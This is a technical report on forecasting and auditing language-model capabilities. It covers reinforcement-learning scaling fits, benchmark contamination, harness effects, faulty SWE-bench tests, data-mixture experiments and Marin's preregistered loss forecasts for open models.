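To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the early part of a run and then let the run continue. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they used the first 50,000 GPU-hours to predict the pass rate up to 100,000. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, they used 16,000 to predict up to 45,000. They excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the fits less stable. They report that the later measurements closely followed the predicted curves. Three repeat runs gave a margin of about ±2 percentage points on the ceiling A, but this margin measures variation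 between runs rather than extrapolation error.

These forecasts extrapolate much less far than the best ones for pretraining. They extend to two or three times the compute used in the fit, whereas OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They also predict the rest of a run that has already begun. A developer can use them to decide whether to continue a run, or to compare two training methods without using much compute before choosing one.

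The pass rate is measured on 1,000 problems that the researchers randomly held out from the training collection, with 16 attempts at each. It is the counterpart of held-out loss, not a benchmark score. Scores on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition also rose steadily during the large runs. But when Khatri and colleagues used smaller batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on the held-out problems continued to rise. In that case, an accurate forecast of the pass rate would have wrongly suggested that the benchmark scores would keep rising too.

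An outsider would also need to know the training method in some detail. At first, the program that generated answers and the program that updated the model calculated slightly different token probabilities, and the training algorithm depends on the ratio between them. Calculating the last layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in the final method, ScaleRL, so its effect depends on the rest of the method. Methods that look better early in training can have lower ceilings. Raising the length limit for the model's answers from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher final pass rate.

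Nobody can yet combine such a curve with a pretraining law to forecast a finished model's performance. The formula holds for one base model and one set of training problems. Llama 4 Scout passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so the ceiling and the speed depend on the base model. Khatri and colleagues leave the relation to pretraining compute for future work.

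### Compute spent on the answer

A finished model's score on a reasoning benchmark depends partly on how much it may write and how many attempts it gets. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the reasoning model o1, reports three scores on the 2024 AIME, all from o1 with the same parameters. The model averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer out of 64 attempts, and 93% when a separate scoring program chose from 1,000.

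Taking the most common answer has an effect similar to marking a multiple-choice question. If 40% of a model's attempts reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong ones, a vote among enough attempts will almost always be right, but if another 45% reach the same wrong answer, the vote will almost always be wrong. A small change in the probabilities can therefore move a problem from nearly certain failure to nearly certain success, and the number of problems close to that tipping point will differ between benchmarks.

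Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds gives higher scores than grading a single attempt. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes, so the true figure is usually lower.

Forecasters can handle differences in evaluation procedure more easily than secret post-training, because an outsider with access to two models can usually give them the same number of attempts. Matching the amount of reasoning is harder. Companies offer settings such as "high" or "max" effort, but the same setting may use different numbers of tokens in different models, and a model trained to reason briefly may gain little from a larger limit. A fair comparison would test each model at several costs and compare the curves of score against cost.

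### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive, game-like environments whose rules a player must work out by acting in them. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 37-point difference comes from the harness, the software that runs the model during the test.

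The lower score is from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The higher one is from the Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use context-management features that its developer designed. Context management determines which parts of a long record stay in the limited text a model can process at once. This matters a great deal in a test where each action may depend on something the model discovered many steps earlier.

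Both scores are valid. The higher one may matter more to a customer who uses Astra with OpenAI's software. The Standard harness score, which the foundation treats as the like-for-like figure, is the better one for comparing Astra with other companies' models. OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the benchmark holds only when Astra runs with OpenAI's own context management.

Mixing scores from the two harnesses would badly distort a trend. The highest score by a leading model was 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July. Six weeks later, the best score on the same harness was 32.5 points higher. A forecaster who used the 99.9% score instead would have recorded an increase of 69.7 points, more than half of it due to the change of harness. The 99.9% also isn't compared with a score for Opus 5 using context management designed by Anthropic,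 which might be much higher than 30.2%.

Researchers can correct for a harness more easily than for most other causes, because they can run every model in the same one. Some bias remains, because a company may have trained its model to work with its own tools, and a neutral harness will then understate what the model can do. Default settings can also understate a model's ability. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had to raise a common evaluation program's default output limit from 256 tokens to 1,000, because some models ran out of space before they reached an answer.

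### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and automated tests check a model's repair for each one. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. It found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that reject correct repairs, and that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measures coding ability well (*OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, The Decoder). Epoch AI later rated the benchmark "Flawed".

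The 59.4% is a share of the tasks OpenAI examined, which were the ones most likely to have problems. It equals about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. If the tests for those tasks rejected every correct repair, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%.

Faulty tests take more marks away from better models, so a forecaster can't ignore them as if they lowered every score by the same amount. Suppose the 82 faulty tasks are no harder than the others, and a new model cuts the true failure rate from 10% to 5%. The measured failure rate falls only from 24.8% to 20.6%, a reduction of about a sixth, although the true rate has halved. Progress therefore seems to slow as models approach mastery, and a formula that assumes a maximum of 100%, such as the direct power law of Krajewski and colleagues, will fit the wrong curve.

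Exposure to the tasks can distort the trend in the opposite direction. Some tests may require a detail that the task description doesn't mention, such as a function name. A capable programmer who has never seen the official fix has to guess that detail, while a model trained on the fix may reproduce it. Anthropic's score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 is just below 83.6%, and the high forecast of 87% for January 2026 by Pimpale and colleagues is above it. Scores in that range may depend partly on passing tests that would reject many correct fixes.

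Outsiders who have every model's result on each task can remove the faulty tasks and recalculate the scores, but they can't do this from a single published percentage. Even with full results, the 362 tasks outside the audit could also have faults, including tests that are too lenient, which would not have caused the frequent failures that OpenAI looked for.

### A mathematics test rebuilt with new questions

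By 2024 many researchers suspected that models did well on GSM8K because they had memorised some of its questions, which are public. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested this by building a near-copy, GSM1k, whose problems no model could have seen.

Writers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed about the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people solved each problem independently, and the team discarded it if their answer differed. The team also removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. Of the 2,108 original problems, 1,205 remained.

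The team tested whether GSM1k was harder than GSM8K, since harder problems could also explain lower scores. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data were older than GSM8K, each scored about the same on both sets. If anything, GSM1k was slightly easier, which would make the measured drops too small.

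The largest drops were about 8 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral models did worse on the new problems at nearly every size and version, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Mistral Large, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models scored higher on GSM1k.

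For a model that scores about 70%, the difference between two independent tests of these sizes has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A drop of 2 or 3 points could therefore be chance, but a drop of 8 points is much larger than sampling noise would explain. The consistent drops across the Phi and Mistral families are better evidence than any of their smaller drops alone.

A model that had memorised some questions could still do mathematics. Phi-2's score dropped 6 points on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

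Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the leading models did so well. Their developers may have cleaned the training data more carefully, or strong models may learn to solve such problems in general even if they have seen some of the answers. The team leans towards the second reason, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

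The researchers then tested whether leaked questions explained the drops. They measured how much probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions, since a model usually assigns more to text it was trained on. The rank correlation between this probability and the size of the drop was only 0.36. Llemma, a fully open model whose developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data, assigned the questions a high probability but showed almost no drop. A Mistral model with additional mathematical training had one of the largest drops but assigned the questions a rather low probability. Its developers may have trained it on reasoning that closely resembled the solutions without using the questions.

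GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest. Leading models had passed 95% on GSM8K by June 2024, and Scale AI had promised to publish the GSM1k problems by June 2025. Once the problems are public, they can leak into training data.

### Giving every model the same practice

Developers can train a model on the test task, for example by including multiple-choice exercises in pretraining or by choosing the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores in small experiments. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt regard this as legitimate and impossible to prevent. They gave every model the same training on the test task and then tested them all again, instead of trying to detect earlier training of this kind.

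They used 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to describe such practices in their reports. They fitted

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is pretraining compute, r is the score from guessing, c is the point at which scores begin to rise, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The constant θ is therefore the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

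The practice material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are normally scored by comparing the probabilities of full answers, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also rewrote them as questions with lettered options and tested models on these versions after the MMLU practice. The table shows the newer models' lead in percentage points.

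| Benchmark | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, lettered options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, lettered options | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the remaining leads was statistically significant. Older models improved much more with practice than newer ones did, and some older models that had scored no better than guessing gained more than 10 points.

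The lettered versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag help to rule out memorised questions as the main cause of the newer models' lead. When models had to compare full answers, newer and older models did about equally well on both benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also removed the letters from MMLU, which reduced the lead from about 7 points to less than 1. If the newer models had memorised the questions, they should have kept some advantage without the letters. They seem to have been better mainly at choosing a letter. An evaluation procedure and a training choice can therefore together produce a large difference that neither would produce alone.

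The researchers also reproduced the effect deliberately. They gave some practice to a copy of each sufficiently large older model, and the copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After all the models received the full practice, both leads shrank to 0.6 points.

Practice also shrank the differences between model families. Before it, Qwen 1.5 had seemed much better than Llama 2 at the same compute, and Pythia did no better than guessing on MMLU. Afterward, all three followed nearly the same trend. Qwen1.5-4B's remarkably high MMLU score for its compute is therefore probably due to the instruction data that Alibaba included in its pretraining.

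Practice also made scores easier to forecast. For the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP without practice, but at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP after 64,000 practice questions. A linear fit of accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before practice and 95% afterwards. A developer could therefore give each model in a ladder the same practice before testing it, but the forecast would be for a model with that practice, which may not be the one the developer intends to release.

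On these benchmarks, the experiment gives little support to the idea that developers had found much better ways to turn pretraining compute into general ability. The newer models' advantage is still useful to someone who needs school mathematics problems answered, whatever training produced it. Newer models were also often smaller and trained on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. Llama 3 8B, for example, matched Llama 2 70B at similar training compute, and it costs far less to run.

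The main experiments cover models and benchmarks from 2022 to 2024. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got similar results on five harder benchmarks and with 36 post-trained models, but all of these came before today's long reinforcement learning runs. The method would be harder to apply now. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for up to 100,000 GPU-hours, and it would be expensive to give every model being compared the same amount of training. Outsiders also need permission to fine-tune a closed model, and companies that sell fine-tuning usually offer it only on top of the post-trained model.

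### Putting test questions into the training data

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions into training data, whereas studies of finished models can only infer that questions leaked. They varied the size of the model (up to 1.6 billion parameters), the number of times it was trained on each question (up to 144) and the amount of training text (up to 40 billion tokens).

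When the amount of training text matched the Chinchilla recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter, even minor contamination raised scores on the inserted questions. With more than five times as much text, the effect could disappear even for questions that had appeared 144 times in training, because later training on other text undid the memorization.

Five times the Chinchilla ratio is about 100 tokens per parameter, so with at most 40 billion tokens, only models of up to about 400 million parameters could have reached that ratio. The version that Bordt and colleagues published in 2025 adds evidence from a larger model, OLMo-7B, which also forgot when they continued its pretraining.

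They also studied weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the parameters slightly at every training step. If the learning rate is η and the decay constant is λ, each step multiplies the parameters by 1 − ηλ, including any change an earlier test question made to them. With invented but ordinary values of η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, such a change would shrink to about 5% of its original size after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot even faster than this. An outsider who knows the learning rates and the decay constant can therefore estimate, without seeing the training data, how much a model should have forgotten.

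Bordt and colleagues conclude that many large models, including Llama 3 405B, have forgotten the data from the beginning of their training. For Llama 3 405B, this conclusion depends on the weight-decay argument, because Meta trained the model on about 39 tokens per parameter, only twice the Chinchilla ratio. Llama 3 8B, with almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, is far beyond the range where the small models forgot.

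A model forgets leaked questions only after a long period of other training. Questions that enter during the last stage of pretraining, or during post-training, are followed by much less text. Developers also concentrate their best mathematical and coding data in those stages, and close matches to benchmark questions are most likely to turn up there. The experiments therefore make an accidental leak from a web page seen early in pretraining less worrying, but they give little reassurance about the later stages.

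*The Contamination Paradox*, a follow-up from 2025, points out that the result seems to contradict other experiments, in which contaminated scores rose with model size and with the number of copies of the benchmark in the training data. It argues that the findings are compatible when one accounts for when a model memorises the test set. The rise with model size is more troublesome for forecasters, because if each model in a ladder sees the same leaked questions and the larger ones remember more of them, part of the improvement with scale will be memorisation.

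### Newer checks for leaks

Mathematics competitions provide new questions every year, which allows researchers to look for leaks without writing a test of their own. Zhang and colleagues, whose estimates of the best scores attainable at a given compute showed mathematics improving fastest, used the 2025 AIME in this way. A model released before the exam can't have trained on its questions, but a later one can. For 90 models, they fitted

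logit(AIME 2025 score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × late

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), MATH-500 is an older set of competition problems, and "late" is 1 for models released after 6 February 2025 and 0 for the rest. If later models had memorised the AIME questions, they should do better on the exam than their MATH-500 scores predict, and γ should be positive.

The estimate was positive, but with a p-value of 0.15 it could easily have arisen by chance. The result is evidence against large, widespread inflation, but is consistent with modest inflation or inflation in a few models. The test also relies on MATH-500 as a stable reference. All 90 models came out after it, so any of them could have trained on it. If later models also memorised more of MATH-500, their AIME scores would look less surprising than they should. A real improvement specifically on hard problems would raise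 γ just as a leak would.

Developers can check for overlap directly because they have the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 post-training tasks with 3,251 questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, about 5 million pairs. It combines searches for identical passages and near-duplicates with an assessment of meaning, which can catch a reworded question that shares few phrases with the original. Outsiders can repeat the search only where a developer publishes its data. A collection that passes may still consist entirely of practice for the test, because the search detects only copied or reworded questions. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, models gained up to 22 points from training on different questions.

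The effects in the table come from different models and benchmarks and partly overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Cause | Size of effect found | Can outsiders correct for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training, with other changes between models | GPT-5 without reasoning scored 14.8 points above GPT-4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, with less training compute | No, for closed models |
| Details of reinforcement learning | One change in numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61% | Only if the developer publishes its method |
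| Reasoning before answering | 22.1 points for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | Partly, by testing models at several levels of cost |
| More attempts per problem | o1 rose from 74% to 93% on the 2024 AIME | Yes, by giving every model the same attempts and selection rule |
| Harness | 37.2 points for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Yes, by using one harness, though it may suit some models better |
| Faulty tests | About 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified | Yes for known faults, with results for each task |
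| Training on the test task | Leads of 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K for newer models | Yes for open-weight models, by giving all of them the same practice |
| Overfitting to a public test, partly from leaked questions | From no drop to about 8 points on GSM1k | Partly, with new questions of equal difficulty |
| Leaks early in pretraining | Clear at the Chinchilla ratio, but could vanish beyond five times that ratio | Partly, if the developer publishes its training settings |

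## What open data, weights and training logs let outsiders check

What a developer releases determines how far outsiders can correct scores for leaked questions, extra training on similar tasks or a favourable test harness. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places models on a range from fully closed to fully open, with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as examples of open-weight models. Four levels of access matter for checking claims about loss and scores.

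| Access | Compute | Loss | Data mixture | Contamination | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures only | Rough estimate | No | No | No | Only whether a figure is arithmetically possible |
| Paid interface | Rough estimate | Usually no | No | Partly, with new questions | Yes, for the model on sale |
| Open weights | Parameters yes, tokens no | Yes, on any text | No | Partly, also from the probabilities of test questions | Yes, also after equal practice |
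| Fully open | Yes | Yes, also partway through training | Yes | Yes for copied questions, partly for paraphrases | Yes, also against forecasts from new small runs |

### Published figures, paid access and open weights

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a single pass through it can give 85.4% or 85.9% but nothing in between. OpenAI's 85.7% for GPT-5 must therefore be an average of several passes, or cover a different set of questions. Someone who has only the published score can't check much more than that. Outsiders can check even less about the losses OpenAI publishes, because it measures them on private code. Epoch AI still uses developers' own unchecked scores for MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag and other older tests when it calculates the widely used Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

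Paid access lets anyone test several models with the same prompts, number of attempts and token limits, or on new questions, as Scale AI did with GSM1k. The results apply to the model on sale that day, which the company can update without renaming. The company also receives the questions, so a private test is less private after its first use. Most interfaces don't return the probability of every token in the tester's own text, and those that do usually run a post-trained model.

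Open weights let outsiders measure loss directly, as Ivanov did on 19 base models, but estimating training compute still partly depends on trusting the developer. Inkling, an open-weight model from the startup Thinking Machines Lab, uses 41 billion parameters for each token. The company says it trained the model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*. With these figures, the 6ND estimate of training compute is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anyone can count the parameters in the downloaded files, but the files don't record the number of training tokens. If the true number were 30 trillion, the compute would be a third lower, and outsiders would have no reliable way to tell.

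*What Carries Forward* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, covers 41 releases from 17 model families. It classes 27 as open weights and 14 as reproducible, meaning the developer also gave substantial access to the training code and to the training data or information about that data. The auditors selected the releases, so these counts don't show how common either category is among all models.

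### Twenty-five corpora at the same compute

A hidden data mixture is the hardest of these gaps to work around, because nobody can rerun a competitor's training with different text. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of text matters by training models on 25 public corpora while holding everything else fixed. The corpora include C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu (a collection of educational web pages), and two large collections, Dolma and DCLM-Baseline. Many of the others are variants of these. Some leave out code, mathematics or Reddit, some keep only the 10% or 20% of documents that a quality filter ranks highest, and three mix Dolma and DCLM-Baseline in different proportions.

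For each corpus, the team trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, on 100 tokens per parameter. The smallest models therefore saw 0.4 billion tokens and the largest 100 billion, which took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. With three random seeds for each combination, this came to 1,050 models and about 820,000 hours on H100 chips. (To save compute, the team stopped the second and third runs early at all sizes but the largest.)

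At any one size, the models trained on the 25 corpora have the same N and D, so a forecast from compute would give them the same score. Their real scores differ, and by different amounts on different benchmarks. ARC-Easy scores vary widely between corpora, while MMLU separates the corpora well because repeated runs on the same corpus give similar scores. The standard deviation between repeated runs of the largest models was as high as 2 points for some corpora. With that much noise, the three-run averages for two corpora would have to differ by about 3 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

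Magnusson and colleagues then tested how often small runs predict which of two corpora is better. For each of the 300 pairs of corpora, they checked whether the one with the higher average score over ten multiple-choice benchmarks at a small size also had the higher average at 1 billion parameters. The rankings from models with 150 million parameters matched those at 1 billion for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each of these small runs used about 2% of the compute of the largest run. If the scores at the two sizes had a joint normal distribution, 80% agreement would correspond to a correlation of about 0.81, and the small-run scores would account for about two-thirds of the variation between corpora at the large size.

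Wrong choices are most likely between nearly equal corpora, where they matter little. But this success rate is for a developer who has every corpus. An outsider who knows a company's N and D exactly but has never seen its training text can't make the comparison.

The compute needed to make a good choice varied greatly by benchmark. On ARC-Easy, runs with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute were informative. On BoolQ, predictions beat chance only when they came from partly trained copies of the largest models. On HellaSwag, Social IQa and Winogrande, predictions were not useful below a certain amount of compute, but improved steadily above it.

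The best measure to use in a small run also depended on its size. Magnusson and colleagues compared accuracy with four measures based on the probabilities of the answers:

- the probability of the correct answer
- the total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong
- the correct answer's share of that total
- the correct answer's lead over the most probable wrong one.

For most small models, the probability given to the correct answer and the total probability given to all the listed answers, right and wrong, did at least as well as any other measure. With such measures, comparing runs that used 0.01% of the target compute identified the better corpus more than 80% of the time on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. That is roughly the compute needed to train a 10-million-parameter model on a billion tokens. Such a model can't write a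 working program, but the probability it gives to a correct one already depends on how much similar text was in its training data. This would also explain why the probability of wrong answers helps, since wrong answers tend to come from the same subject as the right ones.

Once the small runs reached about a tenth of the target compute, accuracy and the measures that penalise wrong answers tended to do better than the first two measures. Two mathematics benchmarks stayed close to chance with every measure. They became predictable only when the team also predicted the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. That prediction is of little use to someone who needs to know how many problems a model will solve.

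Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of fitting a scaling law to several model sizes, and none chose between corpora better than ranking them at one size for the same compute. The best two-step version predicted accuracy at 1 billion parameters with an average error of 2.6 points, and the plain version had an average error of 3.1. These errors are small for benchmark forecasts, but too large to separate corpora that differ by 2 or 3 points. The extrapolation was also very short, because the fits included models of about 700 million parameters, whose runs used 43% of the target compute.

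Three other versions had average errors of 17 to 65 points. Two of them predicted accuracy directly from scale with a full S-curve, which has more constants to estimate than the direct power law of Krajewski and colleagues. The third had separate terms for parameters and tokens, but their effects couldn't be distinguished because every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter.

The experiment is limited to small base models with no post-training, and most of its tests are multiple-choice, marked by comparing full answers. Anyone can extend it because the corpora and models are public.

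### Families of fully open models

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters. For these models, the table below shows in brackets the number of parameters used per token, which is the right N for computing 6ND.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, largest | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2 × 10²² |
| Marin Delphi, largest | 25 billion | 0.63 trillion | 9.4 × 10²² |
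| DCLM 7B | 7 billion | 2.6 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Marin Snowball | 67 billion (2 billion) | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Marin 32B | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Marin 535B | 535 billion (23 billion) | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

EleutherAI, a research group that works openly, built the Pythia models for studying how language models change with size and during training. The group trained each size on two versions of the Pile corpus, one with duplicates removed. According to Magnusson and colleagues, this was the first controlled comparison of two corpora in a public model family.

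DCLM is a project for finding better training text. Its developers compared many ways of filtering web pages in small training runs, then published the best corpus and a model trained on it. They didn't release the models from the small runs, so outsiders can't check how well those runs predicted how the corpus would perform at full size.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) develops OLMo. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* describes the third generation, which has models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and comes with the training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs. Ai2 later added a reasoning model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. In October 2026 it released Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models.

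Marin, which began at Stanford and now belongs mainly to the non-profit Open Athena, publishes its experiments while they are running, including the failures. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Marin's 67-billion-parameter model, Snowball, used a tenth of the compute of the older Marin 32B and beats it on the tests that Marin chose for the older model's launch. The architecture, optimizer and data all changed, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the data alone. But it shows that a forecast from compute can be badly wrong even between two models from the same project.

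Other developers now release just as much. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model with checkpoints from every major training stage, including reinforcement learning. The Swiss project behind Apertus lists every dataset it used, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) extends the list to post-training data, images and sound. Marin 535B has by far the most parameters in the table, but Apertus 70B used about 2.5 times as much compute.

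### Forecasts published before the run ended

OpenAI published its forecasts for GPT-4 only after the model was finished. Marin posts forecasts for its large runs on GitHub beforehand and streams the training loss live, so it can't drop a failed forecast without outsiders noticing.

Marin built the Delphi models for this purpose. It fitted a scaling law to the small models and predicted the final loss of the largest, which took 10²³ FLOP, about 300 times as much as the runs used for the forecast. The prediction was within 0.2% of the actual loss, according to Marin's *About Delphi*. Under the published Chinchilla formula, a 0.2% difference in loss near that scale corresponds to a difference of about 11% in compute.

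The next forecasts were for mixture-of-experts models. Marin predicted a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for each token (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The run finished less than 1% below that, so its loss was between about 2.23 and 2.25. According to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026), Snowball also came within 1% of its target. These are good results, but by the same formula, a 1% difference in loss corresponds to about 1.7 times the compute.

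In September 2026, Marin published a forecast of its 535-billion-parameter model's loss on Paloma, a benchmark that covers many kinds of text. Marin based the forecast on runs 300 times smaller. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the results matched the predictions early in the run. Pretraining finished on 5 November, almost four weeks ahead of schedule.

Marin made this forecast harder to refute than the earlier ones. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls the prediction a lower bound on performance, because Marin planned to keep improving the model during the run. A better result than predicted would therefore agree with the forecast even if the scaling law were wrong. The public log shows that Marin updated the data mixture, later moved to a second mixture, and lengthened the text the model processes at once from about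 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. Such changes can shift the loss without changing the model's ability. Dial warns, for example, that Snowball's training loss isn't comparable with that of the 129-billion-parameter model, because Snowball's text contained more code and code is easier to predict.

Outsiders can also use logs to find faults that would spoil an extrapolation. In one small test model, the largest jump in a gradient (the signal used to adjust the model's parameters) was about 6 times the typical size. Raising one learning rate by 20% increased this to about 60 times, and raising it by 40% increased it to about 700 times. The original setting had looked fine, so a developer who never tried the others might have used a nearly unstable recipe for the large run.

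Researchers outside these projects have begun to make forecasts from the logs. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) describes a small language model fine-tuned to predict a run's final loss and full loss curve from its training settings. The method needs examples of badly chosen settings, which companies rarely publish. *Pre-training under infinite compute* supplies logs of about 2,000 runs on Marin's software. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) collects losses and benchmark results for 485 published models.

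### Searching a corpus for test questions

The simplest way to find leaked questions is to search the corpus for identical runs of words. Here is an invented example: "A baker makes 24 loaves on Monday and half as many on Tuesday. How many loaves does she make in total?" It has 21 words, which gives nine overlapping runs of 13 words. A program removes punctuation, converts the text to lower case, and looks up each run in an index of the corpus. Once the index exists, a lookup is fast even for trillions of tokens.

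A website might contain the same problem in other words: "On Tuesday a baker made half as many loaves as on Monday, when she made 24. What was her total for both days?" A model could still learn the answer, 36, from this version. But the longest run of words the two versions share is "half as many", and a search for three-word runs would also return a huge number of unrelated pages. A search for longer runs would miss this copy, as well as translations and formulas typed in a different notation.

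Searches can also compare meanings. A neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages that have similar meanings, and the program looks for lists that are close to each other. A corpus of 6 trillion tokens contains 12 billion passages of 500 tokens. Comparing each with the 14,042 questions of MMLU would take about 170 trillion comparisons, so in practice programs use approximate searches that can miss some matches. Somebody must also choose how similar two passages have to be to count as a match. A search with a strict threshold misses paraphrases, but loosening it too far flags legitimate practice on the same kind of problem.

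A search of the training corpus may find an exact match for a test passage even though the question and answer never appeared there, because many reading tests take their passages from Wikipedia. Fully open models help researchers interpret a match because their developers publish the order of the training data and save checkpoints during training. A researcher can find the training step at which a question appeared and compare the probability of its answer in the checkpoints just before and after.

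Marin found a leak in its 32-billion-parameter model during the last stage of pretraining. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) traces the leak to a stored copy of a mathematics dataset. Marin cleaned the data and repeated the stage.

### An audit from start to finish

The largest Delphi model is a good subject for an audit because Marin published both its design and exact counts of its parameters and tokens. The first step is to check its compute. The model represents each token by 5,376 numbers and has 51 layers, a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and an inner width of 21,504 in its feed-forward networks. These figures determine the number of parameters:

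| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, per layer | 4 × 5,376² | 115,605,504 |
| Feed-forward network, per layer | 3 × 5,376 × 21,504 | 346,816,512 |
| Normalization, per layer | 2 × 5,376 + 2 × 128 | 11,008 |
| All 51 layers | 51 × the sum of the above | 23,584,084,224 |
| Input and output embeddings | 2 × 128,256 × 5,376 | 1,379,008,512 |
| Final normalization | 5,376 | 5,376 |
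| Total | | 24,963,098,112 |

Marin's token count, 628,172,521,472, exactly equals 74,884 batches of 2,048 sequences with 4,096 tokens each. Marin lists 74,883 steps, presumably because its program counts from zero.

With these values, 6ND is 9.4 × 10²² FLOP, 6% below the stated 10²³. The approximation leaves out the operations that compare tokens in the attention layers, about 13.5 billion per token here. It also counts the input embeddings, which the model looks up instead of multiplying by them. Correcting for both gives 1.00 × 10²³, which matches the stated figure.

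The second step is to measure loss on fresh text. Marin built the training mixture from three public collections and published the programs that reproduce it, so an auditor can search the mixture for each test document instead of trusting the document's date. Delphi uses Llama 3's tokenizer, so its loss per token is directly comparable with a Llama 3 base model's. If losses varied between documents with a standard deviation of 0.4 nats, the average over 500 documents would have a standard error of 0.018 nats, several times the error in Marin's forecast. The difference between two models on the same documents would be much more precise. If Delphi did well against Llama 3 on Marin's usual validation text but poorly on the fresh text, the auditor should suspect that some validation text had got into the training data.

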